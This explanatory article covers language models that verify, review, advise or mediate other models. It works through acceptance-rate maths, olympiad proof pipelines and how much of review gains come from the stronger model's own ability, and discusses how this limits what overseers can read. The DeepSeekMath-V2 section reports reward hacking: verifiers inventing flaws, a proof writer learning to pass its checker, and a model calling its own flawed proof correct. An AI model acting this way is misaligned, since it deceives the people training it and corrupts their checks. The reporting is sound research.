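# Language models that check, advise or mediate other models, and what this does to capability and oversight

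## What it means for one model to check or mediate another

Many AI systems that look like a single assistant run more than one language model. One model does the work, and another accepts or rejects the result, rewrites it, gives advice along the way, takes over part of the task, or rewords what people see. Developers mostly add the second model to get better answers, or equally good answers for less money. Each addition also creates more text, some of which the people responsible for the system never see.

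A language model is a program that takes in text and returns text. Each time it does this is a call. Training fixes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A model on its own has no memory between calls, according to Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). It therefore has only its weights and its context to draw on, where the context is the text available to it as it produces its output. Most current models also write reasoning text (or chain of thought) before they answer. According to *Thinking*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for the Claude models, the model uses this text to restate the problem, try approaches and drop the ones that fail.

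An agent is a model plus a harness, which is what engineers usually call the program that lets the model act. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for an action such as listing the files in a folder. The harness carries out the request, adds the output to the prompt and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool call. A single agent can repeat this loop hundreds of times for one user request. The harness can send different prompts to different models and can leave parts of the history out of any prompt, so a developer can use it to bring in a second model.

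### Where the second model stands

Here, the base model is the one whose work another model checks, advises on or mediates. Elsewhere, the phrase often means a model fresh from pretraining. A second model is a separate call that acts on the base model's work, using either different weights or the same weights in a fresh context. When it acts largely determines what it can do.

After one model has answered, another can act as a verifier, which accepts, rejects or scores the answer without rewriting it. In *Networks of Networks* (2024), several model calls each propose an answer with an explanation, and another call judges the proposals one at a time. The system returns the first proposal accepted, or a random one if all are rejected.

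A reviewer has more power than that because it can change the answer. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, Zhang and Shrestha (2026) give the reviewer the question and the base model's full response, with a warning that the response may be right or wrong. The reviewer then writes a complete solution, and its answer is final whether or not it changed the original. A selector, which can be a model or a plain program, only picks one of several answers. Those answers come from calls that had no access to each other's text, whereas a reviewer has always read the answer it judges.

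The second model can act as an advisor during the work. Anthropic released a ready-made version of this in April 2026. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a cheap model that runs the whole task and consults a more capable one when it meets a decision it cannot reasonably solve. According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the working model requests advice by making an empty tool call, and Anthropic's server forwards the full transcript to the advisor. The advisor returns a plan or a correction, and the working model carries on. The advisor has no tools of its own, so it can't edit files and can influence the task only through the model it advises.

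An orchestrator divides a task among subagents, each of which is a model call that receives one part in its own context. Hugging Face distinguishes subagents from tools because a subagent does its own reasoning and can call tools and other subagents, and its caller doesn't need to know how it reached its result.

Finally, the second model can stand between the system and the person. Anthropic's interface shows developers a summary of a model's reasoning. Anthropic states that a different model writes this summary, and that the summary never goes back to the model that did the reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025), written for developers who run the company's open-weight gpt-oss models themselves, recommends a similar summariser that also blocks harmful content. Such a summariser changes what a person learns about how the answer was produced, but it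 cannot improve the answer, which doesn't depend on it.

### The same weights in a fresh context

A model can count as a second model to itself because separate calls don't share memory. Two calls to the same weights share everything that training produced, including blind spots, but the later call has no access to the earlier one's false starts unless somebody pastes them in. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) calls this context independence, meaning that the reviewer's findings depend on the finished work and not on the conversation that produced it.

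Checking models differ in how much of the original context they see. One of Song's reviewers receives only the work, and another also receives the original request. Anthropic's advisor receives the entire transcript, but as quoted material under separate instructions. In each case, a new prompt presents the earlier work as something to examine.

A model that rereads its own answer within one conversation is a borderline case of one model checking another. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no outside feedback. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) ran a version on their harder reasoning questions in which the model answers, critiques its answer and then revises it. Each step can be a separate call, but if all the calls belong to one conversation, the context still contains the whole first attempt as the model's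 own earlier turns, so no fresh reader checks the answer.

Self-correction can still work. On logic puzzles where a proposed solution is easy to check, a second pass removed about two thirds of the errors on average across five models. But on one set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Mistral Large's score fell from 27.75% to 26.5% after a second pass.

The evidence does not yet show that review in a fresh context works much better than rereading in the original one. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts and scored each review by F1, a measure that rewards finding errors and penalises false alarms. Review in a fresh session scored 28.6%. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference well within chance, and only a repeated review in that same session did clearly worse, at 21.7%. The distinction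 between the two cases therefore rests on what the context contains rather than on a large measured difference in results. This makes rereading a useful baseline, a simple alternative that a real second model ought to beat.

### Cases near the edge

Compilers and unit tests accept or reject work, but neither is a second model. A compiler rejects a program that breaks the rules of its language, and a unit test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. *Networks of Networks* notes that unit tests and simulators can serve as the verifier. Anyone who has a unit test can read the criterion it applies, which someone wrote beforehand, whereas a model's verdict comes from weights that nobody can read line by line. For ordinary code, they can also rerun the test and get the same verdict. Compilers and tests also provide outside evidence, such as what the code does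 when it runs, which a second model without tools can only guess at.

Routers fall outside the definition too. Zhang and Shrestha sort multi-model systems by when each part acts, and a router chooses which model should answer before any answer exists. The router therefore has no work to act on, and the chosen model then works alone. Cascades are less clear-cut. A cascade runs a cheap model first and calls a stronger one if the output looks unreliable. If a model judges the output's reliability, that model is a verifier in the full sense, but a stronger model that then answers from scratch only replaces the first one.

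Speculative decoding is harder to classify because it has two models, and one accepts or rejects what the other wrote. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) introduced it to save time. A model normally needs one full run to generate each token (a word or fragment of a word), but it can score several existing tokens in a single run. So a small draft model proposes a few tokens, and the large target model computes in one run the probability it would have given each one.

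The draft model gives a token x probability q(x), and the target model gives it probability p(x). The procedure keeps each drafted token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement token x with probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)).

An example with only two possible tokens, "April" and "March", shows why this works. The target model would choose April 70% of the time and the draft model 40%. The procedure keeps April whenever the draft model proposes it, which is 40% of the time. The draft model proposes March the other 60% of the time, and the procedure keeps half of those proposals, or 30% of all cases. It replaces the remaining 30% with April, the only token to which the draft model gave too low a probability. The output is therefore April 70% of the time and March 30%, which matches the target model.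 In general, if p and q are the target and draft models' probabilities, a token x is output by acceptance with probability min(p(x), q(x)) and by replacement with probability max(0, p(x) − q(x)), which add up to p(x).

A bad draft model therefore only wastes time. Leviathan and colleagues measured a speed-up of two to three times on an 11-billion-parameter model. By their formula, even using a table of which word tends to follow which as the draft model would make translation 1.25 times as fast. Adding a draft model gives the target model no new ability and hides nothing, because the target model alone could have written the same text with the same probability.

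The guarantee depends on the exact rule. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) mentions a widely used shortcut that draws the replacement from p itself. In the example, the shortcut would produce April 61% of the time, so the draft model's probabilities would affect the text.

### One bug, three runs

Suppose an online shop imports orders from its suppliers. The function that reads the order dates treats the first number as the month, and treats it as the day only if that fails. It reads a British supplier's 25/12/2026 correctly, but records the same supplier's 03/04/2026, which means 3 April, as 4 March. A developer asks a coding agent to fix this.

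When the agent works alone, it opens the file, changes the function to always read the day first, runs the existing tests and reports success. In another run, a reviewer receives the request and the proposed change, finds that American suppliers use the same function, and returns a corrected version that looks up each supplier's date format. In a third run, the agent consults an advisor before it edits anything. (Anthropic lists this as a typical time for its own coding agent to consult an advisor, along with when it is stuck on a recurring error or about to declare the task complete.) The advice is to find out what else calls the function. The agent sends one subagent to search for those places and another to write tests for ambiguous dates, then makes the change based on their reports.

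| Run | Texts it produces |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | Instructions and tool descriptions; the developer's request; the agent's reasoning text; its tool calls and their outputs; the changed code; a closing message |
| With a reviewer | All of these, with the agent's code and message now only a draft; the review instructions; the reviewer's reasoning text; the final code and message |
| With an advisor and two subagents | Everything from the run alone; the advisor's instructions and its copy of the transcript; the advisor's reasoning text; the advice; two task briefs; each subagent's instructions, reasoning text, tool calls and outputs; two reports back to the agent |

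Even a single agent leaves an incomplete record of its reasoning. Bolin shows that Codex receives each piece of reasoning as a short summary together with encrypted content. Adding an advisor makes the record less complete. Anthropic drops the advisor's reasoning before returning the result, so only about 400 to 700 of a typical 1,400 to 1,800 tokens are returned as advice. With certain advisor models, the developer receives even the advice only in encrypted form.

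The code itself is also evidence, of a different kind from these texts. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. A flight-booking agent may say at the end that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Here the outcome is what the function does with 03/04/2026. Anyone who can run the code can find that out without reading the transcript, but they won't learn from running it why the lone agent overlooked the American suppliers.

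### Who is watching

An overseer is anyone responsible for watching the system, and there are four kinds. The user is the developer who asked for the fix. The operator is the company that deploys the coding tool, writes its instructions and decides which model calls feed into which others. The provider trains the model and usually serves it. An outside auditor, such as a regulator or an independent evaluator, generally depends on the information the others share. One party can have several of these roles. For example, a programmer who runs an open-weight model on a home computer is both user and operator.

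Access to a model's raw reasoning depends on the model and the reader. OpenAI makes the raw reasoning of its gpt-oss models available to developers for analysis and safety research, but tells them not to show it to end users. Anthropic offers no setting that returns the raw reasoning of its Claude models, so operators see a summary at best.

Any arrangement of this kind raises the questions of what the second model adds to performance and which overseers can still read which parts of the work. The reviewer in the example may have caught the mistake with the American suppliers because mistakes are easier to spot than to avoid. Or it may be a stronger model that would have written the right fix at the first attempt, in which case the shop needed only that model. If the dates go wrong again a month later, somebody will want to find where in the reasoning, advice or delegated work the mistake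 arose. Whether they can depends on who they are and how many models took part.

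## When checking an answer is easier than producing it

A second model can improve a base model's results without being any better at the task, as long as recognising a right answer is easier than finding one. Researchers call this difference the generator-verifier gap. For example, finding the two primes whose product is 829,348,951 takes a long search by hand, but anyone given 7,919 and 104,729 can multiply them in a couple of minutes to check the answer.

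Checking an answer is much easier than producing it when the answer comes with evidence that it is right. A model writing a proof has to find a chain of steps that reaches the goal, and most chains don't. A model checking the proof only has to check whether each step follows from the earlier ones. Programs with tests are similar. In the online shop's case, a good fix depends on finding out who else uses the date function, but a test that inputs a British supplier's 03/04/2026 and expects 3 April immediately shows whether a given fix handles that date.

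Checking a bare factual claim is almost as hard as producing it. Suppose a base model answers that a little-known treaty dates from 1871. The answer contains no steps to check, so a verifier without a search tool either has the date in its weights, in which case it could have answered the question itself, or has to go by how plausible 1871 looks.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared how much verification helped on different tasks, using 37 open models and nine benchmarks. Models solved the problems and judged whether solutions were correct. Verification helped most on Sudoku, 3SAT (puzzles that ask for true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions), the school word problems in the GSM8K benchmark, and AIME, an American mathematics contest. It helped less on commonsense questions, social science and graduate-level natural science. Matrix multiplication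 was not among the tasks that gained most either, although it requires no factual recall. Solving a Sudoku can take a long search, while checking one only requires looking for repeated digits, but the models had no such shortcut for checking a matrix product.

### What false acceptances cost

Suppose one attempt at a problem is right with probability p. The verifier accepts a right attempt with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. Then a share pt of all attempts is both right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong but accepted anyway. Among the accepted attempts, the share that is right is

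pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

If a base model is right 30% of the time, 100 attempts produce on average 30 right answers and 70 wrong ones. A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers (t = 0.9) and 20% of wrong ones (f = 0.2) then accepts 27 right answers and 14 wrong ones, so 66% of the accepted answers are right. If f is only 0.02, the verifier accepts an average of 1.4 wrong answers, and the share rises to 95%.

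Acceptance multiplies the odds that an attempt is right by t/f, which is 4.5 in the first case and 45 in the second. Lowering f can raise this ratio much more than raising t can. A verifier that accepted every right attempt (t = 1) but kept f = 0.2 would raise the share of accepted attempts that are right from 66% to just 68%.

The formula does not include the number of attempts, n. The hundredth attempt, if accepted, is as likely to be wrong as the first, so drawing more attempts can't raise the share of accepted attempts that are right above 66%. It only makes the verifier more likely to accept something. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the exact result for a system that submits a random accepted attempt, or nothing if the verifier rejects them all. The system's chance of submitting a right answer is that same share multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, where s = pt + (1 − p)f is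 the chance that the verifier accepts any one attempt.

People often quote a more flattering number, the chance that at least one of n attempts is right. This is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, known as coverage, and it approaches 100% for any p above zero. With p = 0.3 and t = 0.9, the figures are:

| Attempts | At least one is right | Submitted answer is right, f = 0.2 | Submitted answer is right, f = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
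| 1 | 30% | 27% | 27% |
| 5 | 83% | 61% | 77% |
| 10 | 97% | 66% | 92% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 66% | 95% |

When a model makes only one attempt, adding a verifier lowers accuracy, because the verifier rejects some correct answers and there is no other attempt to use instead. Iyengar found this with a coding agent on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues. The agent made one attempt per issue, and filtering those attempts with a model that judged the proposed fixes cut the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%.

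Real verifiers can be much worse than the one in the example. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, eight language models acting as judges accepted an average of 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. At p = 0.3, those rates would raise the share of right answers from 30% to only 44%.

The formula also describes a single problem, so applying it to an average over many problems can mislead. Suppose a base model is right 60% of the time on half of the problems and never on the other half. Its average is still 30%, and after one round of checking with t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, 66% of the accepted attempts are still right. But if the system keeps drawing attempts until the verifier accepts one, it will eventually give a wrong answer to every unsolvable problem. It will answer 87% of the solvable half correctly, or 44% of all the problems.

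Real models are uneven in this way. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, solves an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Iyengar puts the actual figure at 61%, which is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. With thousands of attempts, coverage reaches 98%, but the accuracy from taking the most common answer stays near 43%.

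This affects whether a cheap model, given enough attempts, could replace an expensive one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested this on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, using the benchmark's original unit tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests as the truth. For several weaker models, even the programs that passed the original tests were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no amount of resampling would have let them catch up. When each wrong program that passed also carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for weak models under high penalties it could be zero. The problems that need many attempts are the hard ones, where p is small. At p = 0.03, even with the good verifier (f = 0.02), only 58% of accepted attempts are right.

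A formal proof checker is not subject to this ceiling. It accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, so f is zero and more attempts can only help. But the proof must be written in a formal language, and most tasks people give language models have no such checker.

### From scores to written checks

Researchers have trained models to check mathematics since at least 2021. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 problems that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve but that the GPT-3 models of the time did badly on. They trained a base model briefly on the training problems and had it write 100 solutions to each. They labelled each solution as correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, then trained a second model on these labels to predict the probability that a solution is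 correct. On a new problem, the base model wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one that the second model scored highest.

Adding a verifier improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger. A large base model with a small verifier did much better than a small base model with a large verifier, which suggested to the researchers that the verifier often relied on fairly coarse cues rather than checking the work thoroughly.

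Cobbe and colleagues also found that, with a 6-billion-parameter model, performance rose until the verifier had about 400 solutions to rank, and then fell. The acceptance formula, under which more attempts never reduce the chance of success, doesn't apply here because it assumes a random choice among accepted attempts, while their system chose the solution with the highest score. A larger search is more likely to turn up a rare wrong solution that the verifier scores extremely highly.

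Choosing the top-scoring answer works better on some tasks than on others. Iyengar examined a score that pools many weaker verifiers. Choosing the answer with the highest pooled score gave 86–93% on MATH-500, compared with about 81% when language-model judges chose. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it gave about 43%, which was worse than asking one judge once.

Trained verifiers continued to improve the results of small models. In *TinyGSM* (2023), a 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 68.2% on GSM8K by itself and 81.5% with a separately trained verifier.

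Those early verifiers returned only a number. Later ones, called generative verifiers, write out a check of the solution and then give a verdict such as "Yes" or "No". The system can use the probability of "Yes" as a score, or average the scores from several checks of the same solution. This makes verification a reasoning task, so a verifier can improve by writing more. A person can also read the check to see which step the verifier marked as wrong.

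### Which mistakes get through

The base model, the verifier and the problem each affect the rates t and f differently. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models and GPT-4o, each as both base model and verifier, on 12 benchmarks. These contained 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 questions that test reasoning about written passages or science. The researchers sampled 64 answers from each model for each problem, and rated a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it.

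On easier problems, verifiers accepted right answers more reliably (a higher t), but their ability to reject wrong answers showed no clear trend. Zhou's case studies suggest that this is because a verifier often works out its own solution and compares the answer with it. On a hard problem that solution is likely to be wrong, so the verifier rejects right answers that differ from it. A verifier that works this way loses much of the advantage that checking is supposed to have over solving.

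Stronger base models mainly raised f, the share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison covered only problems that every base model had got wrong at least once, so the gap did not arise simply because the strong models' errors came from harder problems. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, while strong ones carried an early slip, such as a missed case, consistently through an otherwise orderly argument. When the verifier rejects only 17% of wrong solutions, f is 0.83, and its acceptance of a solution multiplies the odds that the solution is right by at most 1.2.

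Unit tests have the same weakness. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early small model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found more false positives among weak models, but they measured them as a share of the programs that passed, not of the wrong programs. A weak model's wrong programs rarely pass, but it writes so many that those that do make up a larger share of its passing programs.

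Stronger verifiers helped more in some cases than in others. On problems of medium difficulty, a model's accuracy at checking answers rose almost linearly with its ability to solve problems. On hard mathematics problems, verifiers' accuracy levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would score 50%. When checking a strong base model's answers, GPT-4o improved results little more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did, because both missed most of the errors.

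Verification therefore helped base models in the lower middle of the range most. On mathematics problems that the 15 models solved 70–80% of the time on average, Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points.

Lu and colleagues measured the benefit directly as verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the base model's accuracy. In the example with f = 0.2, the gain is 36 points. Across 144 pairings of models, verifier gain predicted the results when a base model kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer, and it did so more closely with ten attempts allowed than with three.

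Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a verifier of another family, a difference related to the errors that solver and verifier share. It may also arise partly because newer models already check themselves. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. A separate check by the same model then mostly repeats the checking it did while solving the problem.

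All of these models are well behind those of late 2026, so the rates are out of date, but the trend in f is harder to dismiss. Verifiers have improved along with base models, but an operator who upgrades only the base model should expect the old verifier to miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

### Checking or voting at the same cost

Verification uses compute that could instead generate more attempts. The natural alternative is majority voting, in which a program returns the most common of several answers without reading the reasoning. Earlier studies had compared the two methods at equal numbers of solutions, and by that measure verification looked efficient. With 32 written checks per solution, it matched voting while using a quarter as many solutions.

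*When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) also counts the compute used by the checks. The trained verifier was allowed twice as much text per check as the base model was per solution, so one solution with 32 checks takes as much compute as 65 unchecked solutions.

Counted that way, voting did better than verification for most practical amounts of compute. With Llama-3.1-8B on 128 MATH problems, verification needed eight times as much compute to match voting, and 128 times as much to beat it by 3.8%. Voting levelled off at around 128 solutions, so compute beyond that point could help only if it was used for something other than more votes.

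The pattern held for other models and subjects, though the amount of compute needed varied. On the harder problems of the 2024 AIME, verification nearly doubled the success rate of voting, using 256 times the compute. With QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, verification needed only four times the compute to match voting on the 2025 AIME, and gained 2.5% with sixteen times. Llama-3.3-70B also gained 2.5% on GPQA with 256 times the compute, but that test had just 64 questions, so the gain was fewer than two questions.

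The amount of compute required depends heavily on how good the verifier is. A verifier trained for the job needed up to sixteen times less compute than the same model given only a prompt. As compute budgets grow, Singhi and colleagues recommend increasing the number of solutions one and a half to two times as fast as the number of checks per solution.

Verification has an advantage over voting on two kinds of task. The first is hard problems where the right answer turns up only occasionally, since a vote will always miss it but a verifier may find it. The second is tasks where matching answers can't be tallied. Two answers of "42" can be counted as agreeing, but two correct proofs of the same theorem rarely match line for line.

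### Two systems for olympiad proofs

The International Mathematical Olympiad has six problems, each worth seven points and requiring a full proof. On the 2025 problems, general models did much better with checking than alone. The best models in *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new competitions, scored slightly under 40%.

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a system around existing models, using prompts alone and no tools. One model fills every role, in separate steps:

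1. It writes a solution, under instructions that put rigour ahead of reaching an answer.
2. It reviews and improves that solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always used up its limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens in the first step, so this step also gives it a second allowance.
3. As verifier, it goes through the solution line by line and writes a bug report. The report separates critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may hold but the argument is incomplete. The prompt forbids it to repair anything.
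4. Optionally, it reviews the bug report and deletes complaints that are mistaken.
5. It revises the solution in the light of the report, and the process returns to step 3.
6. The system accepts a solution only if it passes the verifier five times out of five, and gives up if serious errors persist.

The pipeline solved five of the six problems whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5 in these roles. Without the pipeline, the models scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% respectively, even though each generated 32 solutions per problem and submitted the one it rated best.

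The acceptance formula supports the rule of five passes. If a verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.2 made independent mistakes, a wrong proof would pass all five checks about once in 3,000 tries, while a right one would pass 59% of the time. The actual protection is weaker because a model that overlooks a flaw once tends to overlook it again. Huang and Yang report from experience that their verifier seldom misses critical errors, but they did not measure how often it does.

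The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of verification, because the pipeline had more reasoning tokens, repeated revision and an unspecified number of fresh starts. Some of the improvement may therefore come from extra compute. An independent test by MathArena supports the size of the improvement. On the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students, the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% and would have placed third among 434 contestants. Gemini alone scored 57.7% and would have placed 92nd.

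DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a model to check proofs rather than relying on prompts. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) starts from a weakness in the usual training method, which rewards a model for a correct final answer. A model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, and many theorems have no final number. Models trained this way often accepted invalid proofs.

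The researchers collected 17,503 proof problems and had a model write candidate proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these proofs, giving 1 to complete proofs, 0.5 to sound proofs with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to fatally flawed ones. The verifier learned to list a proof's problems and then score it. Its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the mathematicians' score.

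Under that reward, a verifier that gives a flawed proof the right low score earns full marks even if it made up the flaws it lists. DeepSeek therefore used analyses graded by mathematicians to train a meta-verifier, which judges whether the listed problems exist and justify the score. After DeepSeek included the meta-verifier's judgment in the verifier's reward, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the proof scores. The meta-verifier also produced those quality ratings, so they show that the verifier learned to meet the meta-verifier's standard, but they are weaker evidence of what a mathematician would conclude.

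The verifier then provided the reward for training a proof writer, which raises the risk that the writer learns to pass the verifier without writing correct proofs. The writer also had to assess its own proof, and part of its reward depended on an honest assessment. This addressed a failure the team had observed, in which a model asked to write and judge a proof in the same response tended to call it correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

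As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. To avoid having mathematicians label all of them, the team had the verifier analyse each new proof many times. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed none of the reported problems, the proof counted as correct. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. It depends on a second generator-verifier gap, since confirming that a reported flaw is real is easier than finding it.

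For the hardest problems, the finished model starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 checks of each, or 4,096 checks before any revision. It keeps the 64 proofs with the best average scores and selects eight checks of each, preferring those that report problems. It then writes a revised proof from each pair of a proof and a check. It repeats this until a proof passes all 64 checks, up to 16 times.

Mathematicians graded the results. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. The fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model could usually identify the real gaps in its own proofs. Being able to tell when it has failed makes the system more useful than its scores alone suggest.

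In both systems the same model wrote the proofs and checked them, so the improvement can't have come from a stronger second model supplying the answers. This seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that models gain little from checking their own work. But the verifiers in that study gave a single verdict, mostly on problems with short answers, whereas these systems check long arguments many times and use the objections to revise them.

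Olympiad problems can no longer show how much a verifier adds to the best models, because those models now reach the maximum score. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 of 42 points at the 2025 olympiad. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a model from the Chinese company RedNote scored all 42 in July 2026. Huawei announced a perfect score the same week, according to *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (InternetUA, 2026). Seven of the 666 human contestants also scored 42. An American investor gave the problems to four other AI systems, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported 42 points for each.

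## Whether the gain is verification or the stronger model's own ability

The olympiad systems each used a single model, but many other systems pair two different ones. If the second model is stronger, it can raise accuracy just by replacing the base model's answers with its own.

Zhang and Shrestha use "capability transfer" for gains that come from the stronger model's own ability, and "verification" only for accuracy beyond what either model reaches alone. They argue that most studies can't distinguish the two because they report only how much the final answers improve on the base model's. In one of their tests, Qwen3-8B reviewed mathematics answers written by Llama-3.1-8B and raised accuracy by 33.2 points. The reviewed answers were still 6.4 points less accurate than those Qwen3-8B gave when working alone on the same questions.

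### Two baselines instead of one

Let B be the base model's accuracy alone and R the accuracy of the final answers after review. Let S and W be the accuracies of the stronger and the weaker of the two models, each working alone. Four quantities then describe a pair:

- The gain over the generator (another name for the base model) is R − B.
- The gain over the stronger model is R − S.
- The capability gap is S − W.
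- The headroom is the share of questions that only the weaker model gets right alone.

When the stronger model reviews, the base model is the weaker one, so B = W and

R − B = (S − W) + (R − S).

The gain over the generator therefore includes the whole capability gap. In the example, Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.9% alone and Qwen3-8B scored 80.6%, a gap of 39.6 points after rounding. Review by Qwen3-8B raised the score by 33.2 points, 6.4 fewer than if it had ignored the drafts and given its usual answers. When the weaker model reviews, the generator is the stronger model, so B = S and the two gains are equal.

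Headroom is the most that a perfect choice between the two models' independent answers could add to the stronger model's score. For this pair it was 1.2 points, so even a perfect choice would have reached only about 82%. Pairs that are closer in ability usually have more headroom. If S and W are the stronger and weaker models' scores and h is the headroom, only the stronger model is right on a share (S − W) + h of the questions, and only the weaker model is right on a share h. Exactly one model is therefore right on a share (S − W) + 2h, and if that share is held fixed, a larger gap between the scores leaves less headroom.

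### Twelve models reviewing one another

Zhang and Shrestha used 12 open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, almost always without extended reasoning. The questions covered four domains: 2,500 problems from the harder levels of MATH, 2,500 knowledge questions, 832 programming tasks and 901 reasoning questions. A program graded every answer. In each domain they picked 12 pairs of models, with gap and headroom varying widely across pairs, and ran every pair in both orders, for a total of 48 pairs and 96 review directions.

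The final answers beat the stronger model alone by a statistically clear margin in only 9 of the 96 directions, and chance would produce about two such results even if review never changed accuracy. When the stronger model reviewed, the final answers clearly beat the base model in 42 of 48 directions but beat the stronger model in just one. When the weaker model reviewed, they beat the stronger model in eight directions and fell clearly below it in 22. For example, review by Llama-3.2-3B lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on programming tasks by 12 points.

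Splitting the questions by which model is right alone shows where the gains and losses come from. The figures are average changes from the base model's accuracy, in percentage points:

| Who is right alone | Stronger model reviews | Weaker model reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Only the reviewer | +8.4 | +1.4 |
| Only the base model | −1.8 | −2.5 |
| Both or neither | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| Total (rounded) | +7.6 | −1.6 |

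The first row is capability transfer, because the reviewer answers those questions correctly without seeing a draft. It accounts for more than the whole gain from a stronger reviewer. On 2.9% of questions, review by the stronger model produced a right answer that neither model had found alone, but on 1.9% it made wrong an answer that both had got right.

The figure of 9 in 96 depends on which models are paired, and an operator with two models of similar ability has better odds. In 26 pairings, a weaker model reviewed one that was less than 8 points ahead of it. Seven of these pairings did better than the stronger model on its own, and seven did clear harm. The two groups had similar room for improvement, and their reviewers contributed their own right answers about equally often, but reviewers in the successful group were better at leaving right answers alone. On questions that only the stronger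 model got right, the final answer stayed right 92% of the time in the successful group and 72% in the harmful one.

### Why a reviewer loses answers it can find alone

One of the MATH questions asks how many natural numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. Such a number must be the square of a prime, and 31² is 961, so the answer is the number of primes up to 31, which is 11. Llama-3.1-8B counted only the primes below 31 and answered 10. Working alone, Qwen3-8B answered 11. When it reviewed Llama's solution, it correctly wrote that the primes could go up to and including 31, but then listed them only up to 29 and answered 10.

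This is anchoring, and it was common. On questions that the reviewer answered correctly on its own and the base model did not, the final answer was right 40% of the time when the stronger model reviewed and 17% when the weaker one did. In most of the other cases, the final answer was the base model's wrong answer. Reviewers kept the base model's right answers much more often, 76% of the time for the stronger model and 85% for the weaker one.

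A model that answers correctly once may fail under a new prompt, so some loss would be unsurprising. Zhang and Shrestha tested for this by giving reviewers their own earlier answers with the same instructions. Of the right answers that only the reviewer had found, reviewers kept 467 of 468 in mathematics and 449 of 493 in the knowledge questions when they reviewed their own answers, but 306 and 218 when they reviewed the other model's. Being prompted a second time therefore explains little of the loss.

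The prompt told reviewers to keep a correct solution, which might have encouraged them to defer to the draft. In four directions, the researchers removed that instruction and told the reviewer to commit to its own answer before using the draft. The reviewer kept 55% of the right answers that only it had found, compared with 61% under the original prompt. However, the draft was already in its context when it committed to an answer, and more than half of the committed answers that differed from the reviewer's answer when working alone matched the draft.

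When a further call showed the reviewer both its own earlier answer and the base model's, it recovered many of the lost answers. On questions where only the reviewer had been right, its final answer was right 77–79% of the time, compared with 42% after ordinary review. But it also went back to its own mistakes, and on questions where only the base model had been right, the reviewer's accuracy fell from 86% to 53–60%.

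### Choosing between two independent answers

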